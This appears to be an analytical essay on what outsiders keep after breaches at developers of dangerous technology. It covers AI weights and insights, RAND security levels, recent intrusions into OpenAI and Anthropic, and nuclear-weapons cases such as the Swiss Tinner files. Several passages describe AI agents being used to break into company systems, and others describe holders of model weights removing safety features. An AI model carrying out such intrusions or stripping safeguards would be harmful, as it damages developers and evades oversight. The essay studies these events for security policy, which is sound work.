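# What Outsiders Keep After a Security Breach at a Developer of Dangerous Technology

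## What can remain in outside hands after a breach

Companies, laboratories and state programmes that develop dangerous technology keep part of their work secret, but they sometimes lose control of some of it. A breach is any event in which protected files, methods or knowledge leave a developer without permission, whether through an intrusion, an insider or an accident. Residual know-how is whatever outsiders can still use after the developer has closed the breach and recovered or deleted what it could. People who study these cases disagree about how long it stays dangerous.

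Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies a trained model and a folder of notes on how the company trained it. He gives both to a foreign firm, spends a few evenings explaining the notes to two of its employees, and introduces the firm to a dealer in restricted computer chips. A month later the company finds out and dismisses him. Prosecutors charge him, police seize the server that holds the files, and the security team closes the gap he used. Even after a response that succeeds by the usual measures, outsiders may keep much of what they gained. The firm may have a second copy of the model, and someone there may have rewritten the notes as an internal manual. The engineer and the two employees remember what they discussed, and the firm and the chip dealer still know how to reach each other.

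These remnants need different remedies, and a developer that treats them all as lost files will declare success too early. Investigators can match a copied file against the original and delete it, provided they find every copy. The rewritten manual may share no wording with the stolen notes, so a search for the original text will miss it. The company has to persuade a court that the content is the same, or move on to a better method so that the old one becomes outdated. An employer or a government can't delete what people remember, but it can bind them by contract, pay them to stay, restrict whom they work for or prosecute them. The chip dealer has nothing to recover, so officials must watch the relationship or end it by making arrests or cutting off the goods. People and firms who secretly supply knowledge, parts or services to one another or to customers form a clandestine network, which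 can be used again for the next theft.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, store and copy, such as the contents of a maintenance manual. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and pass on mainly by working together. For example, an engineer in a chip factory may be able to tell from the pattern of faults on a wafer which machine has drifted out of adjustment, but struggle to explain how she knows. In a breach, a thief can copy the manual in a second, but outsiders ordinarily gain the engineer's skill only if she joins them or someone trains beside her for long enough.

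Memory and tacit knowledge overlap, but a person can also remember explicit knowledge, such as a formula, and write it out again later. A dismissed insider may therefore keep both explicit knowledge he can write down and tacit knowledge that is useful only when he does the lab work himself.

Commercial lawyers have long had to deal with the fact that people remember confidential material. Companies that show each other such material, such as before a joint project, sign a confidentiality agreement, and some of these agreements contain a "residuals" clause. The clause typically lets the receiving company keep using ideas and know-how that its staff retain in unaided memory, without consulting the documents or having memorised them in order to reuse them. It commonly grants no licence to patents or copyrights. Receiving companies want the clause because an engineer who has studied another firm's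 design cannot separate what she learned there from what she already knew, and they do not want to be sued over her later ideas. Disclosing companies often resist it because the most valuable idea in a document may also be the easiest to remember.

A residuals clause acknowledges that a partner can return every document and still keep what its staff learned from reading them. A developer that has signed one may have little legal recourse against that partner later. The clause applies only between the parties who signed it, and only to material the owner chose to show, so it does not protect someone who steals the material.

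### Weights, insights and what a recipient still needs

In AI, most of the attention has gone to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT to itself, and customers only send in questions and get answers back. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

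An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. An outsider who had learned of this technique before publication would still have needed a model of his own, but he could have used the technique to improve every language model he trained from then on. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that keeps up with the improvements for two years needs an eighth of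 the computing power for the same result.

A company can keep model weights, which are large files, on a few guarded servers, but insights are harder to contain. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so a thief can get it by copying the code, taking a document or getting a developer to talk. Recovering the stolen code does not undo what a developer has already said. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The team listed 44 routes by which outsiders might obtain insights. Six were additions to RAND's earlier work on weights, including former employees and drawing out secrets in conversation.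 Participants treated human sources as the most serious category of threat. This is the judgement of twenty specialists rather than a count of actual thefts, but it is consistent with the fact that developers carry insights in their memories.

The recipient is the person, group, company or state that ends up with the leaked material or knowledge. What it can do with the leak depends on its complementary resources: the computing power, materials, equipment, staff and working organisation that the work also requires. A stolen recipe for training a frontier model is of little direct use to a group without a large data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that such a group could still use the recipe to fill one gap or sell it to someone better equipped, so even a weak recipient's contacts matter.

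A leak also has to give the recipient something that others lack. The recipient's exclusive advantage is what the leaked knowledge lets it do that others cannot yet do, and this advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. Shelf life is how long knowledge stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. The RAND team estimates the shelf life of AI insights at anywhere from weeks to years.

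### How well the leading AI developers guard their systems

RAND's 2024 report on model weights set out five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to insights. A system at level 1 can probably stop an amateur, roughly one person with some skill, several days and up to $1,000. Level 2 is meant to stop a capable professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on an opportunistic attempt. Level 3 covers criminal groups, on the order of ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money but already have access. Level 4 should hold against the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, with about a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million. Level 5 is for the most capable states' top-priority operations, with a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion,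 and RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The first two levels amount to ordinary good practice, but the last two would change how a company works, through isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of the measures may be impossible without a government's help.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic sit at or just below level 3. Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other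 government hackers*, Gupta's summary for the Hindustan Times. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Anthropic said that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the task needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

The exact grade is a matter of judgement, because RAND offers its levels as benchmarks without a compliance scheme. The broader point is better supported, because Anthropic had conceded it. Gupta notes that in a risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the required standard. The grade also concerns weights. A company can be at a lower level for its insights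 than for its weights, and the publicly known breaches at AI developers have mostly involved insights.

### Breaches on the public record

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. According to a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company. That account of the hacker's access does not establish what the hacker kept in notes or in memory, and a channel that every employee can read may still hold valuable insights.

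Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that information circulated widely inside the company. Most of the code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code or any model weights. AI research grew out of universities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used a relatively open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. This openness also means that more employees remember details of the companies' work when they leave.

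Outsiders could reach that repository in July 2026. Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, working with one of Anthropic's models, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there into some internal systems. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* cites people familiar with OpenAI's architecture, who described the repository as a store of the company's algorithmic secrets but did not think it held weights. The researchers said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had fixed the fault on its side and revoked the affected access. It also said its own review had found only "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes.

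In October, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, announced that it had broken into Anthropic's systems. It had been taking part in a programme under which Anthropic pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for days without success, and its AI agents then found a way in within twelve hours. Cathedral said it had reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages, including some from channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models.

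Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had reached no source code or weights, that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. The two sides still disagree about how serious the breach was. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its actions, while Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. There was no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

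Anthropic's assurance about code and weights is important, but it does not rule out the loss of insights, which can fit in a message of a few lines. Otherwise, these last two cases are weak evidence about what know-how outsiders keep, because the intruders were researchers who came forward and the developers could ask them what they had seen. The cases do show that outsiders could get in, and a hostile intruder would have left the company to reconstruct the loss from its own records. Insiders and accidents can also put information in outside hands. Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in a conference room, and the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked by accident.

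None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, recorded no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. No later one has appeared in news coverage up to early December 2026. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that had copied a weight file would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might not know.

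Rivals can also obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model on its answers, a practice called distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this with millions of requests to American models. The agencies describe it as a violation of the American companies' terms of use, and it should be counted separately from the theft of weights.

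The AI record is therefore short, and most of it is too recent to show what recipients did over the following decade. Evidence covering that long a period has to come from other technologies, mainly nuclear and biological weapons programmes, but also leaked software exploits and chipmaking.

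## Three views of how long a leak matters

Writers on dangerous knowledge give three main answers to how long a leak stays dangerous. The first is that the loss is permanent, since nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy. The second is that copies matter less than the people who know how to use them, so a capability fades when those people retire or their organisation falls apart. The third is that rivals will soon reach the same knowledge anyway, so a leak does its harm in the months before they do. Most of these arguments come from debates about nuclear disarmament and publishing AI models rather than theft, so they need some adjustment before they fit a breach.

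### A leak is permanent

The view that a leak matters permanently rests on three premises. Copying a file takes almost no effort, so a recipient with one copy can have ten by the evening. A recipient who says he has deleted everything cannot prove it, because handing over an empty disk doesn't show that no other disk exists. And one surviving copy is enough to replace all those that investigators destroyed. The conclusion is that a developer can never again rely on the material being secret, however well the police and the courts do their work.

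The argument that knowledge of nuclear weapons is permanent is decades old. A group of prominent American scholars of defence and international relations compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished." MacKenzie (1996) quotes the passage in *Knowing Machines* to dispute it. The American writer Jonathan Schell also argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make these weapons, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*.

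In AI, the same argument appears in work on open-weight models. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that developers cannot withdraw access to weights they have published. A hosting site may take the file down, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, with no central server holding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to recall every copy once weights are public, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of such models as quick and irreversible.

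The developer also loses its means of supervising the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for restricting access to the most capable systems, says that a developer can monitor use, limit requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or shut the model down while the model stays on its own servers. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. The holder of that copy can retrain it, remove its safety features, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware and pass the result on. Others can then spread the altered version, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, so one skilled person's tampering can serve many people who lack the skill. This already happens with published models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have tuned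 specifically to disable safeguards.

A theft is in some ways easier to contain than the deliberate releases discussed above. A published model may have thousands of holders, most of whom have broken no law. A thief starts with one copy and usually wants to keep it from others, because he loses his exclusive advantage once everybody has the file. Investigators who move quickly may therefore have only a few machines to find. The thief also can't put the file on a public hosting site without drawing attention to it, and a cloud company that found stolen weights on its servers would have good reason to remove them.

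In other ways a theft is worse than a release. A developer that releases a model chooses which one, can test beforehand how it behaves with its safeguards removed, and knows when outsiders got it. A thief may take a stronger model than the developer would ever have published, and the developer may not notice for months. After a release, outside researchers can study the same file that criminals have and prepare defences against it, but they usually have no access to a stolen model. Whoever holds the stolen file can also publish it at any time.

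The argument for permanence therefore depends, in the early days of a theft, on whether a copy escaped the first search. Once someone publishes the file, the argument is close to certain, but it shows only that a copy will continue to exist. A file can exist for decades without anyone being able to do much with it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* itself expects some of the misuse risk from the largest published models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

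### Capability fades without people and organisations

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argue that humanity could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons even though the physics and the published documents would survive. They reason that designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which people keep alive only by practising it and handing it on in person, so it decays when practice stops and disappears when the last practitioners die without successors. A later team with all the documents would have to work out the missing skill by trial and error, which would be more like inventing the weapon again than copying it. The weapon would therefore have been "uninvented" in what they call "an important (though qualified) sense". They suggest that a break of about two generations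 might be enough.

They support the first premise with the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, and the experience of states that tried to reproduce an American design.

Before Los Alamos opened in 1943, some leading physicists thought it would have little to do once factories had produced the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, had thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from engineering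 that the physicists had expected to be routine. These figures show how badly the physicists underestimated the engineering, but they are weaker evidence of tacit knowledge, since the staff could have written down much of what they worked out.

The interviews give more direct evidence about skill. American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgement. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling. Older staff also remembered a voluntary halt in testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. As senior people left, those who remained came to trust the programs more, and one interviewee recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality".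 A test after the halt showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The staff had kept their documents and programs throughout, but without testing they had lost one way of finding errors in them.

MacKenzie gives three reasons for not overstating the thesis. A later team would know that the task was feasible, which would encourage it and focus its work. It could draw on skills from civil nuclear power and from non-nuclear military engineering. There might also be a route to a crude weapon that needs less skill than the large state programmes did. Specialists disagreed about this, and nobody was known to have tried such a route.

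The difference between a breach and uninvention matters more than any of these reservations. Uninvention requires every practitioner in the world to stop work, but after a breach the developer's own staff are still practising, and the recipient may be able to hire one of them. MacKenzie and Spinardi give good reason to expect that files alone will serve a recipient badly at first, and that the recipient's own team will lose its skill if its funding ends, but they do not show that the leaked files become harmless.

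Later research at Los Alamos suggests that skill does not always fade when practice stops. In 2012 Benjamin Sims, of the laboratory, and Christopher Henke published a study of how American weapons scientists coped with the end of nuclear testing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, summarises their account of what they call sociotechnical repair. The government invested heavily in the laboratories, which turned to modelling and simulation for the knowledge that had once come from tests. Officials united the programme around "stockpile stewardship", the upkeep of existing warheads, and used it to justify the cost. Sims and Henke concluded that knowledge of this kind needs continual maintenance, which takes great effort even when the aim is only to keep the weapons as they are. If they are right, the time since the last test is a poor measure of how much skill has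 been lost, because an organisation that pays for a substitute for practice can keep much of its capability through a long break and starts to lose it when the upkeep stops.

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, widened the argument from skills to the whole system that produces weapons. He describes a weapons complex as materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, held together by constant work. "Meanings" are the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary, without which politicians stop paying and young scientists choose other careers. Ritchie borrows the term "weak decline" from the technology scholar Koretsky for cases where a state stops making or using the technology but keeps the other parts, and can restart without much trouble. In strong decline, the parts have gone or no longer fit together, and the state has to reinvent what it once knew.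 To illustrate this, he quotes MacKenzie's picture of a world where libraries might still hold manuals on motor mechanics, but there are no car factories, petrol or roads, and nobody alive has ever driven.

His best evidence is the American attempt to stay ready for nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and from 1993 a presidential directive required it to be able to resume within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists they could call back. Even so, a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los Alamos judged the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".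 Another analyst counted fifteen specialties that an underground test must combine, and thought the United States no longer had the expertise to integrate them.

The case is hard to dismiss because a rich state was trying to keep this ability and had ordered its own officials to do so. It is also narrow, because the state kept its warheads and went on paying people to look after them. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative, since no established nuclear power has yet disarmed, and he accepts that a state willing to ignore time, difficulty and cost could probably rebuild. He also cites research finding that almost nothing disappears completely at first. This suggests that a recipient of leaked knowledge would slowly lose its ability once its team or its supplies break up, with much of the danger in the early years.

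AI weights fit this view less well than nuclear weapon designs do. Someone who obtains a design still has to build the weapon, but a weight file is already the finished model. An AI training recipe is closer to a weapon design, because its recipient still has to train the model.

### A leak mostly buys time

The third view compares the leak with what would have happened without it. Other developers are working on similar problems, and one of them will eventually find or publish what the thief took. Whoever holds the stolen copy then loses their exclusive advantage, and the harm caused by the leak is whatever they did with that advantage while they had it. If a firm steals a model in January and could have downloaded an equally good one in September, the theft gained it eight months.

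Most of the premises come from the debate over open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, also says these models are rapidly closing the gap, but stresses that nobody can recall them and that users can get round their safeguards.

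In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that controlled exports of advanced chips and certain closed weights but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration scrapped it that May. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the US government "cannot effectively restrict the global spread of advanced AI capabilities" once developers publish weights. The same reasoning applies to theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a company gains little by guarding its weights and a thief gains little by stealing them.

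OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the larger model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Anyone could already download a model that gave such help, so what mattered was how much gpt-oss would add. The researchers still concluded that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk. Comparing a model with what is already public can lower the estimated harm without reducing it to zero.

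Nuclear history also offers some support. MacKenzie recounts a 1946 report that a high-school physics teacher had worked out the size of an atomic bomb from the US government's published history of the project. Students at Princeton and MIT later drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print a writer's conjectures about how a hydrogen bomb works, and the US government went to court to stop it. The case failed, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses. So outsiders could work out secret ideas without a leak. They were still a long way from a weapon, and MacKenzie's main argument is that such ideas are not enough to build one. The ideas in a leak may lose their value within a few years, while the skill to use them remains scarce for much longer.

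The view's main weakness is that "others" is undefined. A state laboratory may well discover for itself what it would otherwise have stolen. But a small criminal group can't train a frontier model, so a rival company's private discovery doesn't help it. The group's gain from a theft lasts until someone publishes an equivalent, or possibly for as long as the group can use the file if nobody does.

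A recipient can also do lasting harm in eight months. He might use a stolen model to break into hospitals or to gain a lead in building the next model, and neither effect disappears when a free equivalent comes out. People who hold this view can accept this by counting such harm as part of what the recipient did with his head start, but then the length of the head start alone is a poor measure of how bad the leak was.

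A leaked model may become more useful with age. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B. After its release in July 2024, new methods appeared that could turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. The commenter concluded that people should judge the spread of a model by the computing power used to train it, since what users can get out of it "will change". A model's abilities on the day of the theft are therefore a poor guide to what the recipient will eventually have. The head-start argument could still hold, because newer public models may improve faster than the stolen one, as DeepSeek's R1 did in the commenter's example.

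Measuring each leak against what is already public also has a problem, because earlier decisions determined what is public. If every developer reasons that its model adds little to the last one released, many small additions can add up to a large one for which nobody feels responsible. The argument works well for judging a single leak but is less suited to setting a general rule on how carefully developers should guard their work.

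### Agreement about a case, disagreement about policy

Opponents of nuclear disarmament and some of its supporters agree that the knowledge of how to build the bomb will persist, but they draw opposite conclusions. Opponents conclude that disarmament is impossible, since any state could rearm. Supporters of what Foreign Policy In Focus calls virtual deterrence reply that the ability to rearm would make a disarmed world stable, because each state would know that the others could rebuild their weapons.

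People disagree in the same way about the difficulty of relearning lost skills. Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, warned that a state which had given up nuclear weapons might find it "terribly hard to re-learn" how to make them. That is a problem for virtual deterrence, which relies on states being able to rebuild. MacKenzie and Spinardi welcome the difficulty. They compare it to friction, which slows and steadies things, and think it would give inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to notice a state rearming.

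Something similar can happen after an AI breach. Suppose again that an engineer takes a model and his training notes to a foreign firm, and that everyone agrees on the following facts. One copy survives the police search. The firm needs six months to learn how to use it well, and ten months after the theft another company publishes a model that is just as good. The firm has therefore had four months in which it could do something others could not.

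Someone who stresses permanence would spend money on preventing the next theft, since nothing the police did afterwards got the file back. Someone who stresses people and organisations would look at the six months the firm spent learning, and try to lengthen them by keeping the engineer away from the firm and cutting off its chips. Someone who stresses the head start would care most about the publication date, use the ten months to help likely victims strengthen their defences, and see little point in pursuing the file for years afterwards. These policies compete for money and attention, although nobody disputes the facts. Each follows from a judgement about which part of the sequence a company or government can change most cheaply.

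The choice also depends on the stakes. If the model could help someone cause a catastrophe in an afternoon, even a four-month advantage is too long, and people who expect rapid catch-up will still want strong protection. If the worst likely result is lost sales, the developer may reasonably accept some leaks.

### The questions that divide them

Other disagreements are factual, and past breaches can help settle them. The first is whether anyone can recover every copy. According to the permanence view, a search will miss at least one whenever the holder wants to keep it. Cases where investigators recovered everything from an unwilling recipient would weaken that view, but they are hard to confirm because outsiders can't tell a complete recovery from one that missed a well-hidden copy.

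The arguments of MacKenzie, Spinardi and Ritchie depend most on whether copies are enough without experts. If recipients with good documents but no experienced staff have repeatedly built working systems in a short time, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than those three suppose. The permanence view overstates how useful files are if such recipients spent years repeating work the originators had already done. The answer may differ between weapons and model weights.

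What insiders do after they leave affects all three views. One willing specialist can supply the skill that the documents lack and explain which of a hundred leaked notes are important. A recipient may remain stuck for a long time if most former staff take ordinary jobs and say little, but average behaviour is a poor guide to the danger if even a few of them sell their help.

Ritchie's account treats materials and institutions, along with skill, as parts of a capability. In a clandestine network, a recipient that loses its supplier to arrests may therefore have to stop, even if it has every file. It can carry on if the remaining members find new suppliers.

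The head-start view depends mainly on how fast leaked knowledge loses value. RAND's estimate for AI insights, from weeks to years, is too wide to settle the question. The average lag between leading and following developers is also a poor guide to any one leak, because how long a leak matters depends on how soon its recipient could have obtained the same capability without it.

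## Whether every copy can be found and destroyed

One of the best-documented attempts to destroy stolen weapons secrets took place in Switzerland. The authorities there had advantages that no company has. They could search homes and detain suspects, international nuclear inspectors helped them, and the cabinet was willing to override its own prosecutors. Even so, the authorities took more than eight years to get from the first seizure to the last destruction, and they lost track of a set of copies in their own building.

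### What the Swiss police seized

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were Swiss engineers who worked for Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which was equipping Libya to enrich uranium. The fullest account of their files is *Affaire Tinner* (2009), by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees secret government activity and has the right to see cabinet papers.

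Federal police searched the family's homes in November 2004 and took a large quantity of documents and data. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the computer files alone came to more than 1,000 megabytes, much of it encrypted and hard to decipher. In spring 2006, experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, found plans for nuclear weapons in the material. Witnesses told the committee that the plans would fill about 200 pages, or 30 to 40 digital files. American officials said that Khan had arranged for someone to digitise plans from Pakistan's weapons programme, and that the Tinners had brought copies to Switzerland. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

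Six American intelligence agents searched the Tinners' home in June 2003 and copied all the electronic files there, according to a letter from the Swiss justice minister. Swiss police seized the family's data in 2004, but in October 2006 a government working group discovered that the Tinners still had the originals. The police went back for them and returned with so many duplicates that the volume of evidence multiplied. The acting chief prosecutor had already warned the minister that the family might have hidden more copies, in Switzerland or abroad.

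### Why the government destroyed the evidence

On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, secretly ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the Tinners while the criminal investigation was still under way.

The justice ministry argued that the weapon plans would make it much easier for a terrorist group or an ambitious state to build a bomb. The heads of two federal offices had inspected the store and thought it was not secure enough to hold the plans for long. The ministry also worried that someone might blackmail the staff who had access. Officials believed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibited Switzerland, as a state without nuclear weapons, from possessing such plans. The United States was also pressing the Swiss to hand over the files or destroy them. It had offered to store the sensitive documents and let Swiss prosecutors consult them, but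 Swiss ministers thought accepting would compromise the country's sovereignty.

The order covered all the evidence because nobody had separated the weapon plans from the business letters and shipping papers. The ministry said that sorting them would take a great deal of work and require more experts, who would then see the plans too. A careful search might also have missed a page.

The Délégation des Commissions de gestion rejected most of this. It found that the cabinet had first considered the danger sixteen months after the justice minister learned of the plans, and that there had been no serious security alert in the meantime. It also found that guards could have protected the store better. It read the treaty as allowing Switzerland to keep the plans for as long as a criminal case needed them. It suspected that American pressure had worried ministers more than the risk that the plans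 would spread, and it judged the destruction disproportionate. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* said that if the Swiss could look after billions in secret bank accounts, "they can guard a few CDs." He suspected that the real purpose was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence agencies.

The committee's best argument was that prosecutors could not guarantee they had seized every copy the Tinners owned, so the risk of a search missing one page in a guarded store was hardly a decisive reason to destroy the files. If Marco Tinner had hidden a disk in another country, shredding the Swiss set would leave that disk in place and destroy papers that might have led investigators to it. The government had a point about the weapon plans themselves, because someone could steal even a guarded copy. But that risk is a much better reason to destroy the 200 pages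 of plans than to destroy the letters and invoices that showed whom the Tinners had dealt with.

### What the destruction cost

The IAEA wanted those letters and invoices. Its experts spent two days with the files in December 2007 and found new information about the network's business relations. In January 2008 they proposed that the Swiss destroy the documents on weapons and enrichment first and let the agency study the rest. A month later the agency asked for a delay so it could look for still unidentified people and companies in the network.

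The cabinet agreed in part. The inspectors had five days to choose what they still wanted to read, and they set aside about twenty binders. Officials destroyed the remaining evidence at the end of February. The agency's experts went through the binders again in April, and the Swiss destroyed them on 6 June. Those searching for further members of the network therefore had some extra months to use the binders, but they lost all the evidence that the inspectors had not chosen.

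The ministry had told the cabinet that the destruction would leave the case against the Tinners without substance and that prosecutors would have to drop it. An investigating judge still opened his inquiry in March 2008. Officials let him read the twenty binders and take notes by hand, but not copy anything. He then asked the federal police to help him find copies of the destroyed documents elsewhere. The head of the Federal Office of Police forbade it, arguing that the cabinet's order implicitly ruled out recovering the documents. Albright warned that the defence could claim the destroyed documents had included proof of innocence.

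The case survived in a reduced form. In September 2012 the Federal Criminal Court accepted a plea bargain. TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports sentences of two years, suspended, for the father, 50 months for Urs and 41 months for Marco. The brothers did not have to return to prison because they had already served enough time in custody. The article also reports that many details of the family's involvement will never be known.

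### The copies that turned up elsewhere

Investigators found the same weapon design on computers linked to the Khan network in Bangkok and several other cities, according to a report by Albright's institute that Crail summarises. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received the digitised designs, and asked how anyone could recover them without knowing who had them. The Tinners refused to tell the Swiss where else the designs might be. Nobody could say whether Iran or North Korea, both Khan's customers, had bought this design.

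The next copies turned up in Bern on 16 December 2008, six months after the destruction was supposedly complete, when the prosecutor in charge of the case came across a police report in his own office's archive. The report was with 39 binders of documents copied from the Tinners' files, including weapon plans. The same parliamentary committee explains how they got there in its section of *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), by the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation. In spring 2006 the police were copying the report for themselves and offered to make another copy for the prosecutors, who accepted to save themselves the trouble. Someone put the binders in the archive because there was no space elsewhere, and the office forgot about them. More copies had reached the courts with the Tinners' appeals, and those also escaped the destruction order.

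Nobody had hidden the copies that the search missed. The cabinet had appointed a senior official to collect every file, and his team spent about six weeks doing so, but he did not systematically check where offices had made copies and where they had sent them. The Tinner set was a paper file that a handful of officials in one small country had handled for four years. An AI company's training notes may pass through shared folders, chat messages, automatic backups and laptops every day, which creates far more chances to miss a copy.

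The discovery restarted the quarrel. The cabinet agreed to give the judge the harmless binders, and he received 24 of the 39 in May 2009. The cabinet wanted to destroy 103 pages of weapon plans and replace them with descriptions. The criminal court objected, and in July the judge and officers from the canton of Bern raided the federal police, but he left with only a safe that he believed held the keys. In *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the justice ministry (DFJP) maintained that the pages could enable someone to build weapons threatening millions of lives. An IAEA expert who had examined the pages told the committee's president that they did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a weapon.

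In the IAEA's legal opinion, possessing such documents was in principle incompatible with Switzerland's obligations, though the purpose mattered. The agency advised that destroying them would be safest once the prosecution no longer needed them. Swiss officials removed the duplicates from the 103 pages, which left 58. They destroyed these, and almost all the rest, under IAEA supervision after the court confirmed in February 2013 that the judgments were final.

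### Buried in a garden in Baghdad

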